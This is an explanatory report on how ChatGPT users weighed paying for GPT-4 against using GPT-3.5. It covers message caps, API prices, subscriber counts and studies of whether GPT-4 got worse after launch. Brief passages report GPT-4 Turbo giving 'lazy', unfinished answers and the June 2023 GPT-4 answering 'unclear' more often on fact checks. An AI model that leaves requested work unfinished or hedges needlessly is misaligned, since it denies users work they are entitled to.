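Under the spring cap, a subscriber who waited 30 seconds for each answer and took 40 seconds to check it would have run out of messages in 29 minutes. Forum users reported similar experiences, including one who used ChatGPT for work every day and complained in the thread *Feedback on GPT-4 limits in ChatGPT Plus* (2023) of hitting the cap within an hour. Someone who asked a few questions a day might never have noticed the cap.

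GPT-3.5 had no such cap, even for free users, so subscribers had a reason to save GPT-4 for harder requests. The cap could also cancel out GPT-4's time advantage, since a user who got a failed answer near the limit might have to wait hours to try again.

### How much did the API cost?

At launch, OpenAI charged developers $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of input to GPT-4 and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of output. The longer-context version cost twice as much. GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $0.002 per 1,000 tokens for both input and output, according to OpenAI's *Pricing* (2023).

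GPT-4 was therefore 15 times as expensive for input and 30 times as expensive for output. For a whole request, the price ratio was 15 × (1 + s), where s is the fraction of tokens that are output. A request with a 500-token prompt and a 500-token answer cost 4.5 cents with GPT-4 and 0.2 cents with GPT-3.5, a ratio of 22.5.

Hansen's warning that GPT-4 was 30 times as expensive as GPT-3.5 is true only of output. A chatbot like Hansen's, which adds passages from a company's website to each prompt, sends a lot of input, so its costs would have risen less than that. Hansen also listed the prices as "per token", which makes them a thousand times too high.

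The price ratio was so large partly because OpenAI had just made GPT-3.5 much cheaper. GPT-3.5 Turbo cost a tenth as much as other GPT-3.5 models when it reached the API at the start of March 2023, according to ITPro's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT API for businesses at competitive price*. GPT-4 cost only 1.5 to 3 times as much as those older models.

The price gap was much wider than the speed gap. Running a large model on more chips makes it faster but occupies all of those chips, so a model that generates text a third as fast can use far more than three times the computation. Some of the price difference may also have been profit margin, but OpenAI did not publish its costs.

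For one person, the extra 4.3 cents per request was small, equal to about five seconds of time valued at $30 an hour. But a business that handled a million such requests would have paid $45,000 for GPT-4 and $2,000 for GPT-3.5, and might have needed GPT-4 only for the difficult requests.

### How did the gap narrow?

GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were both much faster and cheaper than the original GPT-4. Their prices and speeds below come from Erdil (2024), *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, and the original's speed comes from Pungas's May 2023 test.

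| Model | Price per million output tokens | Multiple of GPT-3.5 Turbo's price | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, spring 2023 | $60 | 30 | about 5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | 20 | up to about 55 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | $10 | 7 | 100–150 |

GPT-3.5 was getting cheaper too. The last two multiples use its price of $1.50 per million output tokens, from an April 2024 copy of OpenAI's *Language models*. The speeds are less comparable than the prices because Pungas tested GPT-4 when OpenAI's servers were under heavy load. Pungas's other figure, 47 seconds for 500 tokens, is nearly 11 tokens per second.

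Erdil infers from these speeds and prices that GPT-4o was about an eighth of the size of GPT-4, though this estimate could be off by a factor of two. One likely reason for the smaller size is distillation, in which developers train a small model to match a larger one, for example on text the larger one has written. Another is that OpenAI had far more users after 2023, so it was worth spending more to train a smaller model that was cheaper to run.

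*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell across the industry by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year. OpenAI's output price fell only sixfold between GPT-4's launch and late 2024, or about threefold per year, but this understates the improvement because GPT-4o was also a better model.

The trade-off between speed and accuracy returned with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In an example of Erdil's, a model writes ten reasoning tokens for each token it shows the user. At 100 tokens per second, a 500-token answer from such a model would take 55 seconds, slightly longer than the 48 seconds Pungas gave for GPT-4. Tight message limits also returned. In August 2025, free users could send GPT-5 Thinking, OpenAI's reasoning model, only one message a day, according to Neowin's *GPT-5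 upgrade sparks backlash from ChatGPT Plus users over new usage limits*.

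## Why did some users pay for GPT-4 and others not?

Most subscribers who explained their choice used GPT-4 for work, especially programming, or wanted features that free users didn't have. Many people who kept the free version found its answers good enough. Others knew GPT-4 was better but didn't pay, because they could get it elsewhere or because the price or the message cap put them off.

### Reasons for paying

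ChatGPT Plus went on sale six weeks before GPT-4 came out. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023) promised access at peak times, faster responses and early use of new features. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, later said OpenAI introduced the subscription to keep the site usable when demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026), an NPR report.

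From March 2023, the main attraction of ChatGPT Plus was GPT-4, and programmers gave the clearest reasons for wanting it. In the 2023 forum thread *Feedback on GPT-4 limits in ChatGPT Plus*, one subscriber wrote that GPT-3.5 was not much use for coding, but that GPT-4 was great and its slowness was tolerable. Another, a consultant who was not a professional programmer, reported saving more than $200 in a few minutes by building something with GPT-4's help. In *Should You Get Github Copilot or ChatGPT Plus as a Developer?*, Walther (2024) had found GPT-3.5's code often wrong but used GPT-4 every day.

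Some users paid for GPT-4 hoping for longer answers. In a post in *Less than 40 requests for paid service is not acceptable. GPT-4*, an Australian subscriber reported paying about A$35 a month because GPT-3.5 did not finish long blocks of code. GPT-4's first reply also stopped early, after 67 lines of a program that needed more than 100, and asking it to continue soon used up the message allowance.

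GPT-4 also helped with work other than coding. In *GPT-4 understands*, a late 2023 thread on the discussion site Tildes, one user said the system they were building to answer questions about Australian law would have been impossible with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The user found more moderate gains in other fields.

Other users cared more about the extra features than about the model. Another Tildes user thought GPT-4 was much slower and only marginally better on average, but called its image generation and image recognition "magical". A writer for the technology site BGR held off subscribing in 2023 mainly because ChatGPT could not search the live web, and became interested once it could. On 10 December 2023 a user of the forum Hacker News asked whether to subscribe, given that Bing offered GPT-4 for free (hackerlight, in *Should I subscribe to ChatGPT Plus*). One subscriber replied that the tool for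 running Python code was "epic" because ChatGPT could use it to build its own tools.

### Reasons for not paying

Shortly after GPT-4's launch, Review Geek's *Is ChatGPT Plus Worth the Money?* advised readers not to spend $20 on the subscription because the free version "behaves similarly". The reviewer noticed no gain in speed and thought that getting in at busy times, though useful, was worth perhaps $5. The review added that people who only wanted things like cookie recipes did not need GPT-4. The reviewer had spent little time with the new model, but ZDNET's *ChatGPT vs. ChatGPT Plus* gave casual users similar advice in early 2024. It recommended GPT-4 for challenging questions but said casual users would do fine without it.

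The message cap drove away some of the people who valued GPT-4 most. One subscriber loved the app but cancelled because their messages ran out after 10 to 20 minutes. Another said they would gladly pay $100 a month if OpenAI removed the cap. Users also often complained that GPT-4 was slow. While the cap was 25 messages, a Reddit user quoted by Cheapism called Plus significantly slower than the free service but "just smarter". Other subscribers left in June and July 2023 because they believed GPT-4 had got worse, as several wrote in *Why should I even pay for my Subscription anymore* (2023).

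Some subscribers regretted paying for GPT-4 because Bing offered it free. In Windows Central's *Why am I wasting $20 a month on ChatGPT Plus*, published around May 2023, editor Richard Devine regretted spending $40 on two months of Plus. He was still waiting for plug-ins, and the subscription added only a model he could use free in Bing.

But some users found Bing a poor substitute. A reader replied to Devine that its answers were usually useless and that even the free ChatGPT was better. In the Hacker News thread, users complained that Bing gave short answers and searched the web when they wanted an answer from the model's training. One pointed out that Bing's default "balanced" mode ran GPT-3.5, and that people had to choose "precise" or "creative" to get GPT-4. Anyone who tried Bing to judge GPT-4 without changing the mode may still have been using GPT-3.5.

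Some people objected to the subscription itself. One Hacker News user would not have subscribed even for €1 a month, because they expected to forget about it or keep paying after losing interest. They would happily have bought prepaid credit instead. Another user suggested subscribing with a temporary card and closing the card after a month, since paying $20 once was much easier to justify than paying it every month.

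### How much use would justify $20?

A third Hacker News user's rule was to cancel after any month in which ChatGPT Plus saved less than $20 worth of time. For someone who values their time at $40 an hour, the subscription has to save 30 minutes a month, or about a minute and a half per working day. At $20 an hour it has to save an hour a month, and at $100 an hour only 12 minutes.

The benefit of paying is the extra time GPT-4 saves compared with the best free alternative. A subscriber who saves five hours a month with GPT-4 but would have saved four and three-quarters with GPT-3.5 gains only 15 minutes by paying. The consultant's $200 justifies Plus only if GPT-3.5 couldn't have done the same job.

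The HumanEval results give a rough estimate of how many programming requests it took for GPT-4 to save half an hour. Suppose each failed answer costs five minutes and GPT-4 takes 20 seconds longer to reply. With OpenAI's scores, GPT-4 avoids 19 failures per 100 requests, which saves an average of 57 seconds per request, or 37 after subtracting the extra wait. Saving half an hour therefore takes about 49 requests, or about 98 with the stricter scores from Liu and colleagues. A programmer who asked for code several times a day would probably have recovered the $20, while someone who asked once a week would not.

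This calculation leaves out the value of the extra features and the harm from errors the user never notices. It also treats every saved minute as money, which is more accurate for a freelancer who can fill the time with paid work than for a student or a salaried employee.

At the API's launch price of 4.5 cents for a 500-token prompt and a 500-token answer, the $20 monthly price of Plus would have bought about 444 exchanges with GPT-4, or 15 a day. At that rate, anyone who averaged fewer would have saved money by paying per request. A subscriber who used up the 25-message cap 18 times in a month would have got 450 messages, slightly more than through the API.

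Those 444 exchanges have to be separate questions, however. The model keeps no memory between API requests, so the user's software has to send the whole conversation again each time. A programmer in the Tildes thread *Stability AI reportedly ran out of cash to pay its bills* had written a tool for chatting with a model and found that long conversations became expensive for this reason. If every question and answer is 500 tokens long, a conversation of n exchanges costs, in dollars:

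0.015n² + 0.03n

One exchange costs 4.5 cents, but a conversation of eight exchanges, which nearly fills GPT-4's original context length, costs $1.20. At that rate, $20 buys only 16 such conversations, or roughly 130 exchanges.

The comparison also leaves out the inconvenience of the API. Users initially had to join a waiting list, they needed a separate program to chat, and the Python tool and plug-ins came only with Plus. Still, several people in the Hacker News thread were spending less than $20 a month. One reported paying $5 to $10, partly because they used GPT-3.5 for simple tasks such as correcting grammar, though this user was also selling an app for chatting through the API.

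Pay-as-you-go access later became much cheaper. Jarrod (2024) made 218 GPT-4o API requests in November 2024, mainly to describe images, and paid $0.62. At that rate, $20 would have covered about 7,000 requests.

### How many people paid?

A small minority of ChatGPT's users have paid at every date for which there are reasonable figures, though the share has grown.

| Date | Paying | Weekly users | Share paying |
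|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | about 35 million | about 700 million (August) | 5% |
| February 2026, individuals only | over 50 million | about 900 million | 5.6% |
| February 2026, with business users | over 59 million | about 900 million | 6.6% |
| December 2026, with business users | over 100 million | about 1.2 billion | 8.3% |

The July 2025 subscriber count comes from *OpenAI Reports 900M Weekly ChatGPT Users, 50M Subscribers, 9M Paying Business Users* (2026), which takes it from earlier news reports. The weekly user count comes from Backlinko. OpenAI's February figures for individuals come from eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026), and the figure of nine million business users comes from DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

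OpenAI announced this week that ChatGPT has passed 100 million paying subscribers. Faisal (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that this total includes business plans, so it isn't comparable with February's 50 million. Compared with the equivalent figure of 59 million, the number of paying users has risen by about 70% rather than doubled. OpenAI has not said how many of the 100 million are individuals.

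There is much less evidence for 2023, when users chose between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Backlinko lists "around 10 million" Plus subscribers, but the figure is undated and appears beside a company valuation from late 2024, so it may not describe 2023. In December, Willison (2023) quoted Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who often asked audiences which version they used. Almost everyone raised a hand for free ChatGPT and almost no one did for GPT-4. A show of hands is less reliable than a survey, but people who attend a talk about AI are probably more interested in it than average, so the share of all users who used GPT-4 may have been even lower.

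Michigan Public reported, using Bank of America's customer records, that only about 3% of American households were paying for any AI service in February 2026. The number of paying households had grown about 10% in a year. The bank's figures exclude people whose employer or university pays.

#### What would people have paid?

Users in 2023 said they would pay very different amounts, from the reviewer's $5 for skipping the queue to $100 for GPT-4 without a cap. One subscriber who believed GPT-4 had deteriorated offered to pay double to get the March version back. Forum users didn't have to pay the amounts they named, so these figures show how strongly people felt rather than what they would have spent.

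OpenAI has since introduced a cheaper plan, ChatGPT Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States and around $5 in countries such as India. Muppidi, of the technology publication The Information, reported that OpenAI expected Go to grow about 36-fold in 2026, to 112 million subscribers, and Plus to shrink by 80%. Go appears to have fallen short of that, judging by December's total for all plans. But the forecast implies that OpenAI thought many more people would pay $8 than $20, and that most Plus subscribers would accept a more limited plan for a lower price. The recent growth in paying users is therefore weak evidence of how many would pay $20.

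### What can we infer from who paid?

Paying made sense if the subscription was worth at least $20 a month more to the user than the best free option. Someone who valued GPT-4 at $15 a month more than GPT-3.5 could notice the improvement and still have good reason to keep the free version. One Tildes user described the improvement as incremental but "definitely noticeable", and usually not worth the expense.

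Many others had never tried GPT-4, so their choice not to pay is not evidence of how it compared with GPT-3.5. The price was also a much larger share of income in some countries than in others. *Try o3-pro in ChatGPT for $1*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that many users in poorer countries will not pay $20 a month. It adds that some people open several free accounts to get around usage limits, which would make the paying share look smaller than it is.

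Paying also doesn't show that a user had noticed a better model. Some subscribed for access at busy times or for image generation. Michigan Public interviewed Jim Arnold, a subscriber who used a customised ChatGPT as a Spanish tutor and had never tried the free version.

Forum posts don't represent the typical user well because people with strong feelings are more likely to write them. Suppose that out of 1,000 subscribers, 100 are delighted, 100 are angry and 800 are mildly satisfied. If 5% of the delighted and angry subscribers post but only 0.25% of the mildly satisfied ones do, the forum will have five delighted posts, five angry ones and two mild ones. Readers would conclude that opinion was sharply divided, although 80% of subscribers were mildly satisfied.

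The subject of a thread also skews the sample. A discussion of the message cap attracts people who have hit it, and few who ask three questions a day. OpenAI's forum was meant for developers, who had more use than most people for GPT-4's strengths. Reviewers were unusual too, because they often paid in order to write about GPT-4. Devine described ChatGPT's paying users as "people like me," meaning enthusiasts, early adopters and the technology press.

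### What changed when free users got GPT-4o?

Once free users also had GPT-4o, with a lower message limit, whether to pay became a question of how much someone needed to use it. CNET's 2024 review, *ChatGPT Free vs. ChatGPT Plus*, found the free version largely as good as Plus while it was using GPT-4o. After users reached the limit, ChatGPT switched to GPT-3.5, which the reviewer thought was good enough for the average person. Anyone who disliked a GPT-3.5 answer could wait a few hours to use GPT-4o again. The reviewer liked Plus but probably would not have kept paying for it.

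Other features also became free, including web search, image generation and image analysis, according to Tom's Guide's *7 ways I use ChatGPT Plus*. All three had been reasons to subscribe in 2023. OpenAI kept adding new features to the paid plan. In a later CNET article, also called *ChatGPT Free vs. ChatGPT Plus* and published a year after CNET's first review, Khan judged that Plus had become worth $20 for people who kept running into the free limits, but still thought occasional users were fine without it.

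In June 2026, according to Michigan Public, free users could send OpenAI's default model only 10 messages every five hours, or at most 48 a day, before ChatGPT switched them to a weaker one. Plus subscribers could send 1,280 a day. According to Sina's *ChatGPT付费用户5000万多吗？* (2026), on 10 August OpenAI removed the limit on free text chats, gave free users a newer default model and added a "Think" button for harder questions.

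### Do free users underestimate AI?

Mollick argued in 2023 that most people were missing why a minority found AI so important because OpenAI had made the "bad" AI free. Matt Shumer, the chief executive of a company that makes an AI writing assistant, revived the argument in February 2026 in his essay *Something Big Is Happening*. He compared judging AI by free ChatGPT to judging smartphones by a flip phone, and wrote that the free version was more than a year behind the paid one. The essay soon had 65 million views on X, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*.

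Some people who advise businesses agreed. Paul Roetzer, quoted by SmarterX, was "always shocked" by how many business users relied on the free version.

Fast Company's *In defense of not paying for AI* (2026) called Shumer's claim about a year's delay "provably false" and recommended paying only to solve a specific problem with the free version. Free users could use the default model in June 2026, though only for ten messages at a time, which supports the objection. Shumer's description better fits ChatGPT in April 2024, when free users still had GPT-3.5 more than a year after GPT-4's release.

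*Response to Matt Shumer's 'Something Big Is Happening'* (2026) also questions Shumer's motives, objecting that people in the AI industry profit from exaggerating its progress. That is a good reason to check Shumer's claims, but it doesn't make them wrong. Mollick, who had no AI product to sell, had made the same point about free users.

Harry McCracken's more substantial objection, in Fast Company's *AI is still both more and less amazing than we think*, is that paying does not remove the flaws that put people off. When he asked Claude Opus 4.6, one of the new models Shumer had praised, about newspaper comics, it repeatedly matched cartoonists with the wrong strips, so a sceptic who subscribed and asked only about comics would have remained sceptical. On the same day, the model wrote a critique of Shumer's essay that McCracken found insightful.

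Shumer's argument is strongest for long tasks. Shumer described telling a model what to build, leaving it for hours and returning to finished work, and METR's measurements from the following months make that plausible. People who only ask a chatbot short questions, whether free or paid, see little of this ability. OpenAI has just widened the gap between what free and paying users can see by releasing Dots, its always-on agent, to paying users worldwide. Free users can now chat as much as they like, but they would have to pay to see what the agent can do.

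## Did GPT-4 get worse after its launch, as many users said?

GPT-4 changed after its launch, and some changes made it less useful for particular jobs. But the most famous evidence of a decline mainly shows that the June 2023 version answered differently, not necessarily worse. That version probably did better than the original on short programming problems, although people who compared the two without knowing which was which slightly preferred the original.

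### The complaints and OpenAI's answers

On 13 June 2023, OpenAI announced new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Software that requested "gpt-4" without specifying a version would switch to the new one on 27 June, according to OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023). Within a day of the announcement, a developer wrote on OpenAI's forum that the new GPT-3.5 was much worse in languages such as French, and begged OpenAI in the thread's title not to withdraw the old version. The thread became the forum's top topic that week, according to Virtualization Review's *New OpenAI Functions Flop Amid 'More Stupid' Dev Complaints* (2023).

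Futurism quotes a user who wrote on 14 June that GPT-4's answers had been especially bad for a couple of weeks and had lost their "creativity and liveliness". Those weeks began before OpenAI announced the June version, so the new version can explain the complaint only if ChatGPT received it early, which is possible. According to The Decoder, many users reported that GPT-4 did worse in ChatGPT than through the API.

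On 13 July, Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice president of product, replied that the company had not made GPT-4 "dumber" and that each new version was smarter than the last. He suspected that people noticed more problems as they used it more heavily, Business Insider reported. Logan Kilpatrick, also of OpenAI, said that the models in the API were "static" and did not change without notice. Willison pointed out that Kilpatrick's statement did not cover ChatGPT, which OpenAI probably updated much more often.

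A week after Welinder's denial, OpenAI conceded that the new versions might do worse on some tasks, though most of its measurements had improved. It also promised to keep the March versions in the API until at least June 2024, nine months longer than planned.

### What changed between March and June

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) sent the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 through the API. In the first edition, from July, they asked the models to think step by step about whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Its average reply shrank from 821 characters to 4 because the June version usually skipped the steps and answered only "No".

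They also gave each version the 50 newest "easy" problems on LeetCode. The earliest public solutions dated from December 2022, long after most of the training data, so memorised answers were unlikely to help. The researchers submitted each reply unedited to LeetCode's automatic judge, which accepted 26 answers from the March version of GPT-4 and 5 from the June version.

In a later version in October, Chen and colleagues added composite (non-prime) numbers to the first test, regraded the code without its formatting marks, and added several tasks.

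| Test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes only (first edition) | 97.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% | 86.8% |
| Primes and composites (later edition) | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counting "happy" numbers (later edition) | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Code accepted as written | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Code accepted without formatting marks (later edition) | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

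### Had GPT-4 lost any ability?

Narayanan and Kapoor answered the first edition in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They distinguish a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does with a particular prompt). A model's capabilities come from pre-training, which developers do not repeat for an existing model. But developers regularly do cheaper training afterwards, which can bring out or suppress a capability. A new version of GPT-4 should therefore have much the same capabilities as the old one, even if it behaves very differently.

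#### The prime numbers

Every number in the first test was prime, so a model with no skill would have scored 100% if it always answered "prime" and zero if it always answered "composite".

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore tested the same four versions on 500 composite numbers. Each was the product of two primes above 30, so that its last digit would not reveal that it was composite. GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June, while GPT-3.5 switched the other way. When the models showed their working, they usually listed the possible divisors without trying the divisions. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that only their default guess had changed.

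The later edition's figures are consistent with this explanation. If half the numbers were prime, a model that always answered "composite" would score 50%, close to the June version's 51.1%. The March version's 84.0% could also come from a simple rule, because the composites included easy ones such as 16,450. About 67% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 end in an even digit or a 5. If the test used a random sample of them, a model that called those composite and everything else prime would score (100 + 67)/2, or about 84%. The match doesn't prove that GPT-4 worked this way, though it did wrongly state that 4,323 is not divisible by 3.

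#### The code

The June versions put a line of formatting marks before and after their code, probably so that a chat window would display it neatly. LeetCode's judge could not run code with these marks. Chen and colleagues had asked for only the code, so the models had not followed the instruction, but someone copying the program out of ChatGPT would hardly have noticed.

With the marks removed, GPT-4 solved 35 of the 50 problems in June, up from 26 in March, while GPT-3.5 went from 23 to 24. GPT-4's lead therefore grew from 3 problems to 11, although with only 50 problems, some of that may be luck. Narayanan and Kapoor were slightly unfair to write that the first edition ignored whether the code was correct. The judge did test the code, but the marks made correct programs fail along with wrong ones.

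#### Why a change in behaviour still matters

The happy-number test is harder to dismiss. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 how many happy numbers lay in a short range. In March it worked through the range and was usually right, but in June it gave only a number and was usually wrong.

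When the researchers did not ask for the steps, however, the June version scored 32.0% and the March version 27.0%. The June version was no worse at answering outright, but it had stopped writing out the steps that made the March version accurate. Another prompt might have brought the steps back, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this would have been little help to someone whose old prompt had stopped working, because people find good prompts by trial and error.

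The problem is worse for software that uses a model automatically. When Chen and colleagues asked for a yes or no in square brackets, the March version of GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time and the June version 0.5%. The June version used the brackets but capitalized "Yes", a change that a person would ignore but that would break a program looking for the exact text "[yes]". Updates could also make software work better. With a standard program for answering questions from Wikipedia, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June, apparently in part because the March version had often ignored the required format.

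James Zou, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

### More caution, and slightly fewer votes

*Global-Liar* (Mirza, Coelho and colleagues, 2024) tested the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 300 news statements from before the training cutoff, half of them true. The models could answer "true", "false" or "unclear". With "unclear" counted as wrong, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.6% in March to 74.6% in June. GPT-3.5 stayed at about 67%, so GPT-4's lead shrank from 14 points to 8.

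Most of the fall came from GPT-4 answering "unclear" more often, 54 times in June compared with 28 in March. When it gave a definite answer, it was right 90% of the time in March and 91% in June, according to Mirza and colleagues' published counts. Those counts also show that about 84% of the statements each version called true were true, although Mirza and colleagues describe the June version as less precise by this measure.

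The extra caution made GPT-4 less accurate overall, because it confirmed only 107 of the 150 true statements in June, compared with 141 in March. It caught more of the false ones, 117 compared with 104, so a user who mainly wanted to catch false claims would have been better off with the June version.

Chatbot Arena's blind votes are the best evidence that the complaints had some basis. In December 2023, Chiang and colleagues rated the March and June versions of GPT-4 separately, at 1201 and 1152. By the Elo formula, the March version should win about 57% of direct comparisons with the June version. The March and June versions of GPT-3.5 had nearly equal ratings, 1106 and 1112. GPT-4's expected win rate against the GPT-3.5 version from the same month therefore fell from 63% in March to 56% in June.

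The site's visitors or their prompts might have changed over the summer, and the March version had never been compared with the models added later. To check, the researchers put the March version back on the site, and it was still doing well after 1,000 new votes. Boredom can't explain the result either, since voters didn't know which version they were judging. Still, a 57% win rate is a small advantage, and a single user would need a few hundred comparisons to be sure of it.

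### The "lazy" answers of December 2023

That winter, users complained again, this time that GPT-4 had become "lazy" and left tasks unfinished. By then, ChatGPT had probably moved to GPT-4 Turbo, a different model from the one users had complained about earlier. The Independent reported that some users suspected OpenAI of shortening answers to save computing costs.

On 8 December, OpenAI (2023) replied that it had heard the complaints, had not updated the model since 11 November and had not intended the change. According to Search Engine Roundtable, OpenAI added that the change might affect only some prompts, and that customers and staff could take a long time to notice it. A fault introduced by the November update could therefore have caused complaints weeks later.

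Another theory was that GPT-4 had learned from its training text that people work less in December, and so did less itself. Rob Lynch, a product manager, found that GPT-4 Turbo wrote longer answers when told it was May than when told it was December, but some others had trouble reproducing this, according to CIO Dive. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* put the difference at 5%, which is too little to explain half-written programs.

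In January 2024, OpenAI released an updated GPT-4 Turbo to reduce "laziness" (OpenAI, *New embedding models and API updates*, 2024). Early the next month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT should now be "much less lazy" (Fortune, 2024). The update is good evidence that the fault was real, since OpenAI would have had little reason to fix something users had imagined.

### What else could make a model seem worse?

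A model can seem to get worse even if it hasn't changed, because users may ask for harder things as they gain confidence. At launch, GPT-4 solved 76% of LeetCode's easy problems and 26% of the medium ones. If a programmer's requests shifted from 80% easy problems and 20% medium ones to half of each, GPT-4's success rate would drop from 66% to 51%.

Users may also have noticed more of GPT-4's flaws as the novelty wore off. In July 2023, Willison (2023) thought this was the most likely explanation, but also complained that OpenAI published no proper release notes, which left users to guess whether anything had changed.

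Luck can also make GPT-4 seem worse when it hasn't changed. If 100,000 programmers each send it ten requests in a week, and it has a 67% chance of solving each one, about 1,900 of them will get three or fewer working answers. Those programmers are the most likely to post that GPT-4 has got worse. People whose first attempts went unusually well may also be more likely to subscribe, and their later results will tend to be more ordinary.

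Someone who had saved prompts and answers from March could have told these causes apart. The test is to run the old prompts again, several times each, and have another person compare the old and new answers blind:

- If the new answers lose consistently, the model or the product around it has changed.
- If they do equally well but the user's recent requests still fail, the requests have probably become harder.
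- If the old answers themselves now look unimpressive, the novelty has worn off.

Repeating each prompt shows how much the answers vary by chance. But few people had recorded answers this way, and ChatGPT users couldn't go back to the March version of GPT-4.

### When the users were right

A chatbot service can get worse even when its model stays the same, as later happened with Claude, made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reported that one bug had degraded some answers from Claude Sonnet 4 between 5 August and 4 September 2025, and that a second had affected Sonnet 4 and two other models from late August. The company later reported three bugs in all. At the worst hour they affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Even then most requests were unaffected,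 so users could honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong. Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand, and said users' detailed reports had helped it find the bugs.

Users complained of a similar decline in spring 2026, this time in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Fortune (2026) reported that some users told the company they felt "gaslit" by its replies. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the decline to three changes the company had made. It had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and told the model to keep its answers short. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. The API was unaffected, so researchers who compared versions through it, as Chen and colleagues had done with GPT-4, would not have detected the decline.

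## Why did people who tried both models reach different verdicts?

Careful, honest users of both models could still disagree because they gave them different tasks, saw too few answers for luck to even out, and wrote their prompts differently. They also had to guess from a handful of replies how each model would do on everything else. Differences in tasks and luck are the best-supported explanations, because researchers have measured both on OpenAI's own models. The main evidence on prompting comes from image models.

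### How much did the mix of requests matter?

A user's task mix is the proportions of different kinds of request that the user makes. Suppose people prefer GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's 53% of the time on casual requests and 85% of the time on hard ones. These figures are assumptions, but Chiang and colleagues found a similar spread between topics when they compared GPT-4 with Llama 2. If a share h of someone's requests are hard, that person prefers GPT-4 this often overall:

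0.53(1 − h) + 0.85h = 0.53 + 0.32h

A user whose requests are 10% hard prefers GPT-4 56% of the time, and one whose requests are 80% hard prefers it 79% of the time. Over 20 comparisons, the first user has about a 22% chance of preferring GPT-3.5 more often than GPT-4, and the second has about a 0.1% chance.

Under the formula, a difference in prompts would explain the gap between OpenAI's blind comparison (70.2%) and Pulse Labs' (53.8%) only if 54% of OpenAI's prompts were hard, compared with just 2% or 3% of Pulse Labs'.

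#### What people actually asked for

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 sort messages by topic so that no researcher needed to read them. The sample came from 1.5 million conversations on personal accounts, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice, made up 28.3% of messages, followed by writing at 28.1% and requests for information at 21.3%. Only 4.2% of messages were about computer programming.

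If programming were the only hard kind of request, the formula would give GPT-4 a preference of 54% for this mix. That is probably too low, because some other requests are hard too. Tutoring and teaching made up 10.2% of messages, and people saw GPT-4's widest lead on MT-Bench in science questions. Counting all tutoring and teaching messages as hard raises the figure to 58%. Either way, the average user would have seen a fairly small difference.

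Programmers used ChatGPT for a very different mix of tasks. *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), an economist's blog post about the study, reports that technical help, which includes programming, calculation and data analysis, made up 37% of work messages from people in computer-related jobs, compared with 16% in engineering and science and about 8% in other jobs. It also reports that 57% of messages from people in computer-related jobs were for work, compared with 40% from people in non-professional jobs.

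Multiplying the two shares gives an estimate that technical requests for work were about 21% of all messages from people in computer-related jobs and 3% of those from people in non-professional jobs. This leaves out technical requests made for fun or study, but there may be few of those. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), 97% of conversations about technical help were for work.

If only these technical requests were hard, then under the formula people in computer-related jobs would prefer GPT-4 60% of the time, and people in non-professional jobs 54% of the time. That 6-point gap is much smaller than the 23-point gap in the invented example, where the figures were 56% and 79%. But these are averages for each occupation, and a programmer who used ChatGPT only for code could easily have had 80% hard requests.

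The data also start in May 2024, more than a year after GPT-4's launch, and users in 2023 were probably more technical. Technical help fell from nearly 12% of messages to about 5% in the year to mid-2025. *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (2023) put coding at 19.9% in conversations that users had shared publicly. People are more likely to share a conversation that impressed them, so 19.9% may be too high for 2023, but 4.2% is almost certainly too low. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) acknowledges that figures for personal accounts also tend to understate technical use, because they exclude company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

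Even the same person could reach different verdicts at work and at home. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely at work as outside it to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something. A programmer might have found GPT-4 indispensable at the office but hardly noticed the improvement when planning a holiday.

### How much could luck change a verdict?

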